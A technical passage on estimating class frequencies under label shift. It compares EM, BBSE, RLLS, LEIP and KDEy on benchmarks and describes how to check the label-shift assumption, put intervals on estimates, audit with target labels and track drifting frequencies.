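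Collecting more target cases reduces only the first part, the sampling error. In the two-Gaussian example, the entire bias of 9.7 points comes from the second part, so a larger target sample doesn't help. The calibration error ε(f) can be split into the smallest error the chosen map can achieve and a fitting error that shrinks like 1/√n with n held-out source cases. More labelled data reduces only the fitting error, so if the map is too simple, as temperature scaling was for classes A and B, some error remains however much data there is. BCTS isn't guaranteed to achieve canonical calibration either. Garg and colleagues use it because it had worked well in earlier experiments.

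With enough labelled data, a simple way to get canonical calibration is to group the cases by the classifier's output and give every case in a group the class rates measured there, as in the three-score test. Grouping by predicted class uses the same information as the hard confusion matrix. But any grouping discards differences within a group, which lowers σ. When Garg and colleagues divided the true probabilities from a mixture of two normal distributions into more and more bins, σ rose and the errors fell. That experiment assumed the true probabilities were known. With real data, small bins have noisy class rates, so at some point adding bins makes calibration worse.

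### Many classes or little held-out data

The maps with biases need enough held-out examples of every class. The fitted bias for a class with n_j held-out examples has a standard error of roughly 1/√n_j or more. For 10 examples, that is at least about 0.32, so the odds of the class could easily be wrong by a factor of 1.4. If a class has no held-out examples, the log loss keeps falling as its bias goes to minus infinity. The fitted map then gives the class a probability of zero for every case, and EM can't undo this.

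A penalty on large biases prevents this. With the penalty, the average predictions no longer exactly equal the label shares, so it is again important to take the source frequencies from the predictions.

With many classes, more data may not help much, even when every class has some examples. On CIFAR-100, Alexandari and colleagues increased both the held-out and the target samples from 7,000 to 10,000 images. Under mild shifts, the error of EM with BCTS fell by only about 5%, while the error of RLLS, the regularized confusion-matrix method, fell by a third. This would be expected if most of EM's remaining error came from the limits of the calibration map, but the experiment doesn't separate the possible causes.

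Calibration can make the estimate worse when there is too little held-out data. In *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update*, with 1,000 held-out CIFAR-10 images and mild shifts, all four calibration maps increased EM's error. With 2,500 images, all four reduced it. Under severe shifts, vector scaling cut the error to about a seventh even with 1,000 images. The two-Gaussian formula suggests that the size of the shift matters because the bias from overconfidence grows with it. When the shift is mild, there is little bias to remove, but fitting the map still adds noise.

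The same paper proposes a new estimator, LEIP, that depends less on accurate calibration. It first counts the predicted classes of the target cases about which the classifier is most confident. It then goes through the remaining cases from most to least confident, corrects each one's probabilities using the frequencies counted so far, and adds the new prediction to the count. Finally, it corrects the probabilities of all the cases using the total count and counts the predictions again. LEIP uses only the most probable class, so errors in the other probabilities matter less. In the setting with 1,000 images and mild shifts, LEIP with BCTS had about half the error of EM with BCTS, and it also beat EM without calibration.

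LEIP's inventors ran these tests themselves, on two datasets with ten classes each. LEIP has a serious weakness when the classes overlap. For example, the three-score test is canonically calibrated and classifies 88% of source cases correctly, but its most confident predictions are all negative, so LEIP would start with a positive frequency of zero. Every later correction would then multiply the probability of disease by zero, and LEIP would estimate that nobody in the target is ill, when half of the patients are. The paper does assume an accurate classifier that is highly confident about most cases, and LEIP shouldn't be used without checking that this holds.

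Another option is to fit fewer parameters. In a simulation with ten classes, Solomon and colleagues fitted only the biases, using 100 labelled cases from the new population. This substantially improved their procedures for choosing informative sets of possible classes. They caution that the method isn't guaranteed to beat temperature scaling. Unlike EM, it also needs some labelled cases from the new population.

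Calibration methods designed for changing data in general may not help. *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) compared methods on eight image classification tasks with natural shifts, a broader problem than label shift. Recent methods built for such shifts didn't necessarily do much better than simpler post-hoc ones, and improving calibration under shift often worsened it on data like the source. That would be a poor trade-off before EM, which relies on calibration in the source and accounts for the change in the target through the class weights.

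## Choosing an estimator: what the comparisons show

EM, BBSE and RLLS can all estimate the target frequencies from the same classifier and held-out data, but their estimates usually differ. Alexandari and colleagues ran the comparison that most later work cites. As far as they knew, nobody had compared BBSE or RLLS with EM before.

### The 2020 benchmark

The researchers compared the estimators on MNIST, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a set of retinal photographs. For each CIFAR dataset, they trained ten networks from different random starting points and held back 10,000 training images. In each trial, they gave the estimators n of these labelled images and n unlabelled test images with new class frequencies. They ran 100 trials for each setting.

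The new frequencies came from a Dirichlet distribution, which generates random shares that add up to one. Its parameter α controls how uneven they are. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* gives examples for ten classes. With α = 0.1, one class makes up 44% of the target and six classes are below 1% each. With α = 10, every class is between about 6% and 13%. In a second kind of shift, Alexandari and colleagues set one class to 1% or 90% and divided the rest equally among the other classes.

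The table shows results for CIFAR-10 with α = 0.1 and n = 8,000. Each entry is the median over the trials of the squared error of the estimated class weights, averaged over the classes.

| Calibration | EM | Soft BBSE | Soft RLLS |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.00795 | 0.00092 | 0.00090 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.00693 | 0.00091 | 0.00090 |
| No-bias vector scaling | 0.00075 | 0.00098 | 0.00094 |
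| BCTS | 0.00022 | 0.00104 | 0.00093 |
| Vector scaling | 0.00020 | 0.00103 | 0.00091 |

Calibration takes EM from by far the worst estimator to the best, though temperature scaling contributes almost nothing to the improvement. Calibration hardly affects the other two methods, which don't depend on it. More data doesn't make up for a lack of calibration in EM. When n rose from 2,000 to 8,000, uncalibrated EM's error fell by only a quarter, while soft BBSE's fell by 70%.

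All these errors are small in practical terms. Each CIFAR-10 class makes up 10% of the source, so a squared error of 0.0009 corresponds to a typical error of 0.3 percentage points in a class's frequency. The typical error is 0.15 points for EM with BCTS and 0.9 points for uncalibrated EM. With α = 10, the choice of estimator barely mattered. EM with BCTS had an error of 0.00047, and the other two had 0.00048.

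On MNIST, with one digit making up 90% of the target data and n = 8,000, EM with BCTS had one-twelfth the error of RLLS. Temperature scaling was also enough for EM to beat RLLS. On CIFAR-10 with the same kind of shift, temperature scaling made EM slightly worse than no calibration, so its success on one dataset does not guarantee success on another.

The retinal photographs are a harder test, because the sick patients are divided among four grades and the labelled sample is small. Alexandari and colleagues took a network that someone else had trained and repeatedly split its 3,514 validation photographs into a labelled and an unlabelled part. They then changed the healthy share from 73% to 50% or 90%, keeping the proportions among the four grades of disease. These are the results with 1,500 labelled photographs:

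| Healthy share | Calibration | EM | Soft BBSE | Soft RLLS | Accuracy gain with EM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | None | 0.197 | 0.434 | 0.411 | 2.2 points |
| 50% | BCTS | 0.195 | 0.464 | 0.423 | 4.6 points |
| 90% | None | 0.057 | 0.026 | 0.024 | 1.6 points |
| 90% | BCTS | 0.010 | 0.014 | 0.022 | 3.7 points |

At 50%, EM beat the other estimators even without calibration, and BCTS barely changed EM's error. BCTS still doubled the gain in accuracy, because the final correction uses the calibrated probabilities as well as the weights. Some of that gain may be unrelated to the shift, since the baseline is the original network, and BCTS's bias terms can correct predictions that were already wrong on the source data.

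The benchmark has two limits. Resampling the test images makes label shift hold exactly, which no hospital can count on. Also, the BBSE and RLLS weights were intended for retraining, which Alexandari and colleagues did not attempt, citing the resources required and the findings of Byrd and Lipton. Their accuracy figures therefore compare calibration methods for EM and do not directly compare EM with BBSE or RLLS. They mention that they also tried applying the BBSE and RLLS weights to the classifier's outputs, and that EM with bias-corrected calibration still did best. They left those results out because the correction sometimes lowered accuracy when the probabilities were uncalibrated.

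### A hundred classes

EM's lead is less consistent on CIFAR-100. With α = 0.1 and n = 10,000, EM with BCTS had an error of 0.116 and RLLS had 0.236. With α = 10, RLLS had the lower error, at 0.073 against EM's 0.088. EM had been ahead at n = 7,000, but RLLS improved much faster as the sample size grew.

These errors can be compared with the squared error from assuming no shift, which means setting every weight to 1. That error is the variance of the true weights, about 0.099 for 100 equally common source classes and α = 10. EM's estimate was therefore only a little better than assuming no shift, and RLLS removed about a quarter of the error. At n = 7,000, RLLS was worse than assuming no shift. Uncalibrated EM was nearly four times worse even at n = 10,000. The comparison is very different under severe shift, where assuming no shift would give an error of about 9.

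It would be a mistake to cite the much larger accuracy gains on CIFAR-100 as a benefit of the correction. EM with BCTS raised accuracy by 24 points with α = 0.1, but also by 21 points with α = 10, when the class frequencies had hardly changed. On CIFAR-10, the gain under the same mild shift was 0.8 points.

A label-shift correction can't plausibly produce 21 points here. Suppose it changes a prediction from class a to class b. The old probability of b was at most that of a, so it was at most 0.5. For a calibrated classifier, the change then adds at most

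[w(b) − w(a)] · p_s(b|x)

to the accuracy. With α = 10, two weights typically differ by about 0.35, so a changed prediction typically adds less than 0.18, and the correction changes only the close calls. To gain 21 points, it would have to change nearly every prediction and have unusually large differences in weight to work with.

Biases in the original network don't explain the gain either. EM gained 20.9 points after temperature scaling, which cannot correct a bias towards particular classes or, by itself, change which class is predicted. An error in the baseline accuracy would explain the figures, but that is a guess.

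### Why the full probabilities help

Garg and colleagues repeated the comparison on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a mixture of two normal distributions, with 100 simulated datasets per setting, and explained the results. EM with BCTS beat BBSE and RLLS throughout. Its squared error was between a tenth and a half of theirs, and its advantage grew with the size of the shift.

Both methods start by summarizing each input. Call the summary z. Under label shift, z has the same distribution within each class in both populations, so the true weights satisfy

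Σ_y p_s(z, y) · w(y) = p_t(z) for every value of z.

In hard BBSE, z is the predicted class, so there are as many equations as classes, and BBSE solves them directly. In EM, z is the whole probability vector, so there is an equation for every possible vector. That is too many to solve from a sample, so EM looks for the weights that give the closest match in Kullback–Leibler divergence. The methods therefore differ in the information they keep about each input and in how they match the two populations, and either difference might explain EM's lead.

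To separate the two, Garg and colleagues ran EM on the information that BBSE uses. They replaced each probability vector with the source class rates among all cases that had received the same prediction. In the three-score example, where only a high score counts as a positive prediction, 120 of the 160 source cases predicted positive are ill, as are 80 of the 840 predicted negative. Each case therefore gets a probability of illness of 0.75 if predicted positive and 0.095 if predicted negative. These probabilities are canonically calibrated by construction, so Garg and colleagues describe the confusion matrix as a calibration method, though a coarse one.

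EM did about as well as BBSE with this version of the classifier, for every dataset, sample size and shift they tried. The two estimates must be identical whenever none of BBSE's weights are negative, because those weights reproduce the observed shares of the predictions exactly and no other distribution can give those shares a higher likelihood. EM's advantage in other comparisons therefore comes from using differences between cases that BBSE treats as the same, not from maximizing likelihood.

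The three-score test shows what those differences are worth. For a summary z and two classes, each target case contributes the information

I = Σ_z [p(z|1) − p(z|0)]² / p_t(z),

and the standard error of the estimated frequency is 1/√(N·I) if the source rates are known. The test's scores give differences of 0.55, 0 and −0.55. With the full scores,

I = 0.55²/0.325 + 0 + 0.55²/0.375 = 1.74,

which gives the standard error of 2.4 percentage points mentioned earlier for 1,000 target cases. If the middle and low scores are merged into one negative prediction,

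I = 0.55²/0.325 + 0.55²/0.675 = 1.38,

and the standard error is 2.7 points. A low score is evidence of health and a middle score is evidence of nothing, so mixing them dilutes the evidence. The hard version would need about 1,260 cases to be as precise as the full scores are with 1,000.

The loss is modest because the test has only three scores. A ten-class network's outputs make much finer distinctions. These distinctions probably matter most under severe shift, when some classes have almost disappeared from the target. Nearly all predictions of such a class are mistakes, and many have low confidence. EM can give low-confidence predictions less weight, while hard BBSE counts them in full.

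For the same reason, the confusion matrix is the better choice when the classifier's probabilities are poorly calibrated. The extra detail in those probabilities helps EM only if it is accurate, and BBSE avoids relying on that detail by discarding it.

### LEIP and the case for counting

In April 2026, *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* claimed that LEIP beat EM. LEIP starts from the most confident predictions and adds the others one at a time. The tests used a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and a small network on MNIST, with 50 random sets of target frequencies for each α. The table gives the mean squared error of the weights, multiplied by 1,000. RLLS, EM and LEIP all use BCTS.

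| Dataset and α | Held-out cases | Classify and count | RLLS | EM | LEIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 0.1 | 1,000 | 53.2 | 7.44 | 4.97 | 3.83 |
| CIFAR-10, 0.1 | 4,000 | 49.6 | 2.78 | 2.81 | 2.39 |
| CIFAR-10, 10 | 1,000 | 1.41 | 4.53 | 3.94 | 2.12 |
| CIFAR-10, 10 | 4,000 | 1.29 | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.41 |
| MNIST, 0.1 | 500 | 13.3 | 10.1 | 1.40 | 0.97 |
| MNIST, 0.1 | 2,000 | 11.5 | 2.58 | 0.32 | 0.26 |
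| MNIST, 10 | 500 | 0.60 | 4.32 | 3.99 | 3.02 |
| MNIST, 10 | 2,000 | 0.45 | 0.63 | 0.59 | 0.44 |

LEIP had a lower error than EM in all 36 comparisons that used BCTS or vector scaling. With temperature scaling on MNIST, it was worse than EM in all nine comparisons.

Under mild shift with few held-out cases, classify and count, which just counts the classifier's predictions, beat every other method, including LEIP. Its bias grows with the shift, so it is smaller when the shift is mild, and the method doesn't require fitting a calibration map or a confusion matrix to a small sample. Under severe shift, it performed very poorly on CIFAR-10.

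EM's lead over RLLS is also less clear here than in the 2020 benchmark. On CIFAR-10 with α = 0.1 and 4,000 held-out images, the two performed equally well after BCTS. EM did better only with vector scaling, a more flexible map, which reduced its error to 1.03 and left RLLS's at 2.81.

The paper gives two sets of tables that differ only in how EM and LEIP obtain the source frequencies. RLLS doesn't use that step, yet its errors on CIFAR-10 with BCTS and α = 1 differ between the tables for all three numbers of held-out images. With 1,000 images, for example, the error is 4.50 in one table and 6.45 in the other. The difference may come from a copying error or a separate run. The table above leaves out α = 1.

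LEIP's theoretical justification is weaker than its results. LEIP uses the lowest recall of any class to decide how many predictions to accept at the start, where recall is the share of a class's members that the classifier identifies correctly. If the lowest recall is 60%, LEIP begins with the 60% most confident predictions and treats nearly all of them as correct. But a lowest recall of 60% guarantees only that at least 60% of all predictions are correct, and the correct ones needn't be the most confident. In the three-score test the lowest recall is 60%, and only about 73% of the 600 most confident predictions in a target sample of 1,000 are correct.

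The claim that LEIP needs a weaker form of calibration than EM depends on unusual definitions. The paper defines the weaker forms, as it does "complete calibration", by comparing the output with the true probability given the full input. Its "confidence calibration" requires the most probable class and its probability to be correct for each input. For LEIP it introduces "top label calibration in changing prior", which requires only that the corrected classifier pick the class that is truly most probable, so a classifier could meet it even with poor probabilities.

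It isn't sufficient for LEIP either. If the score is the only information anyone has about a patient, the three-score test satisfies every definition in the paper, yet LEIP still fails on it. LEIP requires its confident predictions to be correct and to include some from every class present in the target. Good image classifiers often meet this condition, but many medical tests don't.

The paper also found that better estimates did little for accuracy. Correcting the outputs raised accuracy slightly with α = 0.1 and made no significant difference under milder shifts. Average recall over the classes fell considerably with α = 0.1, and the paper concludes that current corrections aren't reliably effective. But the correction should lower recall for rare classes if each example is assigned to its most probable class, as with the road pixels in the satellite image, and the remedy is again to use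 a different decision rule.

### Densities instead of probabilities

KDEy is a more conservative alternative that keeps the detailed scores but doesn't take them at face value. Moreo, one of its inventors, writes that it has outperformed other methods in recent evaluations. It first estimates how the classifier's probability vectors are distributed within each class, by placing a small smooth bump, or kernel, at the vector of each labelled source case:

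g_j(q) = (1/n_j) · Σ_{i: y_i = j} K(q − f(x_i)).

Here n_j is the number of held-out cases in class j and K is the kernel. KDEy then looks for the mixture of these class densities that is closest to the target in Kullback–Leibler divergence, which amounts to choosing the frequencies π that maximize

Σ_i log Σ_j π_j · g_j(f(x_i))

over the target cases. This is EM's likelihood with one change. EM obtains the class distributions from the reported probabilities through Bayes' rule, and KDEy measures them on labelled data, as BBSE does. An overconfident network therefore needn't mislead it, since the network is overconfident in the same way in the target. In exchange, KDEy has to estimate a density, which becomes difficult with many classes, and someone has to choose the width of the kernels. If they are too wide they blur the classes together, and if they are too narrow the densities follow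 the noise in the sample.

HDy, a cruder related method, uses histograms of the scores and a different measure of distance. With three bins, it would solve the three-score example exactly, because an equal mixture of the two classes' histograms reproduces the target shares of 0.325, 0.30 and 0.375.

Moreo's label-shift experiments used ten two-class datasets of 1,473 to 5,473 cases, on subjects such as wine quality and spam. He drew 100 target samples of 250 cases from each dataset, with 0 to 100% positives. One of his measures for the corrected probabilities is calibration error, the average squared gap between the predicted probability and the observed share of positives in 15 bins, multiplied by 100. In samples this small, even perfect probabilities can score up to about 1.0 because of sampling noise.

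With logistic regression, EM averaged 1.04 over the ten datasets, leaving little room for improvement. Applying BCTS first brought the average to 1.01. Platt scaling on the source, with no correction for the shift, averaged 3.91. LasCal, a recent method that chooses a temperature specifically for label shift, averaged 2.22. Moreo's new method, DMCal, averaged 1.23. It estimates the frequencies with HDy and gives each bin the share of positives in the fitted mixture.

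With naive Bayes, a simple classifier known for extreme probabilities, LasCal had lower error than EM on nine of the ten datasets, whereas EM had lower error on nine with logistic regression. Adding BCTS to EM with naive Bayes changed the score by less than 0.01 on six datasets, probably because the classifier's probabilities were so close to 0 or 1 that they gave the calibration map almost no usable information.

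The worst case was the yeast dataset, where EM scored 35. Giving every protein a probability of 0 would score about 33 on average, so the corrected classifier was practically useless. LasCal did better, scoring 11, but a constant probability of 0.5 would score about 8, so this doesn't mean that LasCal recovered much information either. Vague predictions can get good calibration scores, so it's worth checking the log loss too.

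In the experiment, a version of KDEy did worse than EM on all ten datasets with logistic regression. This is weak evidence about KDEy as normally used, because Moreo turned it into a calibration method by applying it separately within five bins of the score, leaving an average of only 50 target cases per bin. The usual procedure would estimate the class frequencies once from all 250 cases and then correct the probabilities.

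In most of these comparisons, researchers were testing their own methods. Public competitions help with this problem, and LeQua, which ran in 2022 and 2024, covers estimating class frequencies from unlabelled samples. Evidence on large pretrained models would also be useful, since they now do much of the classification that small networks did in 2020. Moreo used the pretrained language models BERT, DistilBERT and RoBERTa, but only to study covariate shift. The rankings above come from much smaller classifiers, and there is no strong reason to expect them to hold for a pretrained model if its probabilities are wrong in different ways.

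### A short guide

The choice depends mainly on how many labelled cases per class you have for calibration and on the size of the shift. You can usually tell from the predicted classes whether the shift is large. The limits in this table are rough because they come from a handful of datasets.

| Situation | Where to start |
|---|---|
| Two to ten classes, at least 200 held-out cases in each | EM after BCTS or vector scaling |
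| About 100 held-out cases per class or fewer, large shift | EM after BCTS or vector scaling, compared with RLLS |
| About 100 held-out cases per class or fewer, mild shift, accurate classifier | Classify and count, or no correction |
| Around 100 classes, large shift | EM after vector scaling |
| Around 100 classes, mild shift | RLLS, if it beats assuming no shift |
| Only predicted classes available, or probabilities that stay poor after calibration | RLLS or BBSE |

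The fourth row may not hold when some classes have very few examples. EM failed in that situation on Esuli and colleagues' news stories, which had 37 classes. KDEy is worth trying when there are few classes and plenty of labelled cases but no calibration map fits well. LEIP is an option only for very accurate image classifiers, at least until someone other than its inventors has tested it more widely.

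Anyone with labelled source data can also run a small version of the 2020 benchmark on their own classifier. They can split the held-out cases in two, use one half to fit the calibration map and the confusion matrix, and resample the other half to several sets of class frequencies, including those they suspect in the target. Since they know the true frequencies of each resampled set, they can see which estimator comes closest and whether any is more accurate than assuming no shift. The resampled sets should be about as large as the real target sample, because the ranking of the estimators can change with the amount of data.

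## Checking the correction and keeping it up to date without labels

Resampling the source data shows which estimator works best when label shift holds, but not whether label shift holds in the target data. The checks below start with the easiest, and only the last needs target labels.

### Can any mixture of the classes produce these scores?

Under label shift, the distribution of target scores is a mixture of the source classes' score distributions. In the three-score test, 30% of positives and 30% of negatives receive a middle score, so 30% of any mixture of the two does too. If 60% of target cases receive a middle score, the label shift assumption is wrong, whatever the new class frequencies are. The tests of Lipton and colleagues and of Saerens and colleagues would detect a shift here but would not show that it isn't label shift.

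The estimators give no warning either. If 20% of target cases score high, 60% middle and 20% low, EM returns a disease frequency of 0.55, the soft confusion-matrix method 0.40 and the hard one 0.27. Under label shift they should agree apart from sampling noise, so a large disagreement is a reason to doubt that label shift holds.

To turn this into a test, divide the scores into groups and find the mixture that fits the target best. Let N_z be the number of target cases in group z, N the total and m_z the share that the fitted mixture gives to that group. The usual measure of misfit is

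X² = Σ_z (N_z − N·m_z)² / (N·m_z).

If the score distribution of each class were known exactly, X² would approximately follow a chi-squared distribution, with degrees of freedom equal to the number of groups minus the number of classes. The three-score test has one degree of freedom, so its 5% threshold is 3.84. With 1,000 target cases and 600 middle scores, the middle group alone contributes 300 to X².

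The test needs more groups of predictions than classes. If there are two classes and only two possible predictions, some mixture fits almost any target perfectly, and the only possible sign of a problem is an estimated frequency below 0 or above 1.

The class distributions are estimated from a source sample, and ignoring their sampling error produces false alarms. Suppose 33% of the 1,000 target cases score in the middle. X² is then 4.3, which would be significant if the class distributions were known exactly. But the source share of 30% comes from 200 positives and 800 negatives, and once their sampling error is included, the difference of 3 points has a standard error of 2.3. The middle share would have to exceed about 34.5% before the test rejected label shift.

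For two classes with continuous scores, ten groups with equal numbers of source cases are a reasonable start. With more classes, cases can be grouped by predicted class and then by confidence. Ten classes with three levels of confidence give 30 groups and 20 degrees of freedom. The group boundaries should come from the source data alone and, as before, all the source cases should be held back from training.

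Simulation takes care of the source noise:

1. Fit the class distributions and the mixture, and record the misfit.
2. Draw new source samples from the fitted class distributions and a new target sample from the fitted mixture, all as large as the real ones.
3. Repeat the whole fit on the simulated data and record its misfit.
4. After a thousand or more repetitions, count how often the simulated misfit is at least as large as the real one. That share is the p-value.

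The same simulation works with other measures of misfit, including ones that need no groups. For two classes, the measure can be the largest gap between the cumulative distributions of the target's scores and the fitted mixture. Standard Kolmogorov–Smirnov tables don't apply, because the mixture was fitted to the same target. Estimators such as HDy and KDEy, which Moreo classes as distribution matching, already minimize a distance between the two distributions, so the remaining distance can serve as the test statistic.

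A significant result in a very large sample may reflect a trivial misfit, so the size of the gaps matters as well as the p-value. Where the gaps occur can also help explain them. A surplus of middle scores could come from a new scanner or from a kind of patient that the source data didn't include, and someone at the clinic may know which. If the misfit is large, the corrected probabilities shouldn't be used until there are labels to check them.

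Passing the test doesn't prove label shift, since other shifts can produce the same mixture of scores.

### Putting an interval on the estimate

A single estimated frequency looks more certain than it is. The bootstrap gives an interval around it. Each round resamples the source cases and the target cases separately, with replacement, keeping each sample the same size as the original. It then repeats every step from fitting the calibration map to correcting the probabilities. After a thousand rounds, the middle 95% of the results form the interval.

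Both the source and target samples need resampling. In the three-score example, with 1,000 cases in each sample, resampling only the target gives EM's estimate a standard error of 2.4 percentage points. Resampling the source too raises the standard error to 3.4 points and widens the 95% interval from 45–55% to about 43–57%.

The corrected probabilities also depend on the source data through the score distribution of each class. The table compares two types of interval for these probabilities. The first varies only the estimated frequency, over its full 43–57% interval, and the second includes all the sampling error. The intervals come from the standard large-sample approximation, and the bootstrap should give similar ones.

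| Score | Corrected probability | Only the frequency varies | Everything varies |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 0.923 | 0.90–0.94 | 0.89–0.95 |
| Middle | 0.500 | 0.43–0.57 | 0.40–0.60 |
| Low | 0.133 | 0.11–0.17 | 0.08–0.22 |

The low group matters most. If doctors treat everyone above 0.1, the narrower interval suggests that the decision to treat this group is safe, but the wider one shows that it isn't. Only 20 source positives had a low score, so the source data provides little information about how often the test misses the disease. Labelling more source positives would help.

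The bootstrap only measures sampling error. If the calibration map is too simple, every resample has roughly the same bias, and the interval can be narrow and wrong, as with the overconfident classifier that gave an estimate of about 80% when the true frequency was 90%. The bootstrap is also unreliable when a frequency is close to zero, because most resamples may then give an estimate of exactly zero, which makes the interval too narrow.

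For small samples, Li, Han and Ma (2026), in *From Matrix Inversion to Constraints*, offer intervals with a guarantee that doesn't depend on large-sample approximations. They put a binomial confidence interval around every entry of the confusion matrix and every predicted share in the target. They then keep all the non-negative weights w that are compatible with these intervals:

C_upper · w ≥ μ_lower and C_lower · w ≤ μ_upper.

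Here C is the confusion matrix and μ contains the predicted shares. Linear programming finds the smallest and largest possible weight for each class. If the error probabilities of the individual intervals add up to 5%, the region contains the true weights at least 95% of the time under label shift. An empty region is therefore evidence against label shift.

The drawback is that the resulting ranges are wide. For the three-score test with two predictions, the method needs six intervals and puts the weight for positives between about 1.6 and 3.8. With a source frequency of 0.20, this gives a disease frequency between roughly 0.3 and 0.75, while the large-sample interval for the same method is 0.42 to 0.58. With 100 classes, the method would need 10,100 intervals, each at a much stricter confidence level.

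Li and colleagues prove that their intervals are never wider than those from the older approach, which solves the linear system step by step with an interval in place of each number. Their intervals were consistently narrower in experiments on news articles, images and driving data.

### Estimating the calibration error without target labels

Measuring calibration normally requires labels, but under label shift, the source labels can stand in for the missing ones. Popordanoska, Radevski and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating calibration error under label shift without labels*, derive the estimator. For a group z of cases with similar probabilities, the rate of class y in the target is

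P_t(y | z) = w(y) · P_s(z, y) / P_t(z).

P_s(z, y), estimated from labelled source data, is the share of all source cases that belong to class y and fall into group z. P_t(z), estimated from unlabelled target data, is the share of target cases in group z. BBSE, RLLS or EM supplies the weights. The estimator then takes the gap between the estimated class rates in each group and the reported probabilities, usually squares it, and averages over the target cases.

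In the three-score example, the formula recovers the true target rates of 0.923, 0.50 and 0.133. The uncorrected probabilities are too low by 0.173, 0.30 and 0.096, which gives the mean squared gap of 0.040 computed earlier.

The estimator is consistent if label shift holds, the source contains every target class, the weights are consistent, and the groups become finer slowly enough that each still gains cases. Its estimate then approaches the true calibration error as both samples grow.

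The estimator's main weakness is that it assumes label shift, which it might seem to test. Suppose someone calibrated the classifier by counting source cases in the same groups and then corrected it with the same weights. The corrected probability of class y in group z is w(y) · P_s(z, y)/m_z, where m_z is the fitted share. The estimator compares this with w(y) · P_s(z, y)/P_t(z). The two differ only if the fitted share differs from the observed one, so for this classifier the estimated calibration error repeats the mixture-fit test. In the target where 60% of cases score in the middle, EM's weights imply that 164% of the patients with a high score are ill, so the problem is obvious. But when the mixture fits, the estimated error is close to zero even if the shift is of another kind.

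The estimator is more informative when the calibration map was fitted on source cases other than those the estimator uses, because it can then detect a map that is too simple or overfitted. It also measures how much the shift harms an uncorrected classifier.

In *LaSCal*, the 2024 version of this work, Popordanoska, Radevski and colleagues tested the estimator on microscope images of lymph nodes, some with tumours. The source had five negatives for every positive, and they varied the target from that ratio to four positives for every negative. The estimates stayed close to the errors measured with labels, but became noisier as the shift grew. With 1,000 cases from each population, the estimator overestimated the calibration error. They consider about 4,000 cases sufficient for this problem. Overestimating the error is safer than underestimating it, because it won't make a bad classifier look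 good. RLLS generally gave the best weights.

They also used the estimator to choose a temperature on the unlabelled target. This is the LasCal method that Moreo compared with EM. The table gives the calibration error for each dataset, averaged over four networks. The classes were equally common in every target.

| Dataset | Uncalibrated | Source temperature scaling | EM with BCTS | LasCal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
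| CIFAR-10 | 10.62 | 4.88 | 4.39 | 4.63 |
| CIFAR-100 | 70.47 | 28.54 | 26.43 | 5.87 |
| Amazon reviews | 19.19 | 6.10 | 3.05 | 3.38 |
| Animal photographs | 19.36 | 17.33 | 19.31 | 14.71 |

LasCal's excellent result on CIFAR-100 may be misleading. Popordanoska and colleagues noticed that LasCal's temperature was much higher than that of other methods and suspected that the optimization process was the cause. A very high temperature gives each of the 100 classes a probability near 1%, which is exactly how common each class was in the target data. Such probabilities score very well on class-wise calibration but are useless for telling images apart. Minimizing calibration error alone does not prevent this, so the log loss on labelled source data, weighted by the class weights, is a useful second measure.

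### Labelling a small target sample

A few hundred target labels can settle what the other checks leave open. The simplest audit labels a random sample of target cases and compares the class frequencies with the estimates. If the estimated frequency is π₀ and the true one is π₁, a two-sided test at the 5% level has an 80% chance of detecting the difference with about

n = [1.96·√(π₀(1 − π₀)) + 0.84·√(π₁(1 − π₁))]² / (π₁ − π₀)²

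labels. Here are some examples:

| Estimated frequency | True frequency | Labels needed |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60% | 190 |
| 50% | 55% | 780 |
| 50% | 52% | 4,900 |
| 10% | 15% | 320 |
| 10% | 12% | 1,900 |
| 1% | 2% | 980 |

Detecting an error half as large takes roughly four times as many labels, so a sensible target is the smallest error that would change a decision. For the three-score test with a threshold of 0.1, the decision for the low group changes once the frequency falls below about 0.42, so labels to detect a 2-point error are hardly worth paying for.

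These numbers of labels are for testing whether the estimate in use is wrong, whatever the cause. Attributing the error to a violated assumption takes more labels, because the estimate also has sampling error. In the example, the estimate's standard error is 3.4 points, so distinguishing a 10-point bias from chance takes about 1,900 labels instead of 190.

An audit can use the classifier's scores to reduce the number of labels it needs. It samples cases at random within each score group, in proportion to the group's size, rather than from the target as a whole. In the example, this takes 57% as many labels for the same precision, because the score explains part of the variation between patients. An audit for an error of 10 points then takes about 110 labels. A better classifier gives a larger saving.

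Sampling by score also tests the corrected probabilities directly. The correction predicts that 92% of the high group, 50% of the middle group and 13% of the low group are ill. If 100 labels from the middle group include only 30 positives, something is wrong even if the overall frequency is right. This test works better with equal numbers of labels from each group. The estimate of the overall frequency should then weight each group by its share of the target.

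The labels must come from cases chosen for the audit. Hospitals often already have labels for some target patients, but usually because a doctor ordered a further test. Such patients are more likely to be ill than others with the same score, so using their labels would make the corrected probabilities look too low.

### When the frequencies keep moving

So far we have assumed that the target's class frequencies are fixed. During an epidemic they change from week to week, so the estimate has to be updated. The obvious method is to use only recent cases, but then we have to decide how recent they should be.

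Suppose a clinic tests 100 patients a day and uses the hard confusion-matrix estimate. The disease frequency is near 50% and rising by one percentage point a day. With a window of W cases, the estimate has a standard error of about 85/√W percentage points. The average case in the window is W/2 cases old, so the estimate also lags behind the current frequency. The errors below are also in percentage points.

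| Window | Sampling noise | Lag | Combined error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 8.5 | 0.5 | 8.5 |
| 5 days | 3.8 | 2.5 | 4.6 |
| 10 days | 2.7 | 5.0 | 5.7 |
| 30 days | 1.6 | 15.0 | 15.1 |

A five-day window is about right here. If the frequency rose a tenth as fast, by only 0.1 points a day, the best window would be almost five times as long, about 24 days, and the combined error would roughly halve, to about 2.1 points. Error in the source rates adds to this, and no choice of window can reduce it.

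The speed of the drift is not known in advance. Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Adapting to Online Label Shift with Provable Guarantees*, avoid having to choose. Their algorithm, ATLAS, updates the model itself instead of correcting its outputs. In each round, it applies BBSE to a new batch of unlabelled cases to estimate the class frequencies. It then computes the model's average loss for each class on the labelled source data and weights these losses by the estimated frequencies. Under label shift, this gives an unbiased estimate of the model's current expected loss, so the algorithm can take a gradient step to reduce it. ATLAS keeps any negative frequencies that BBSE produces, because replacing them with zero would introduce bias.

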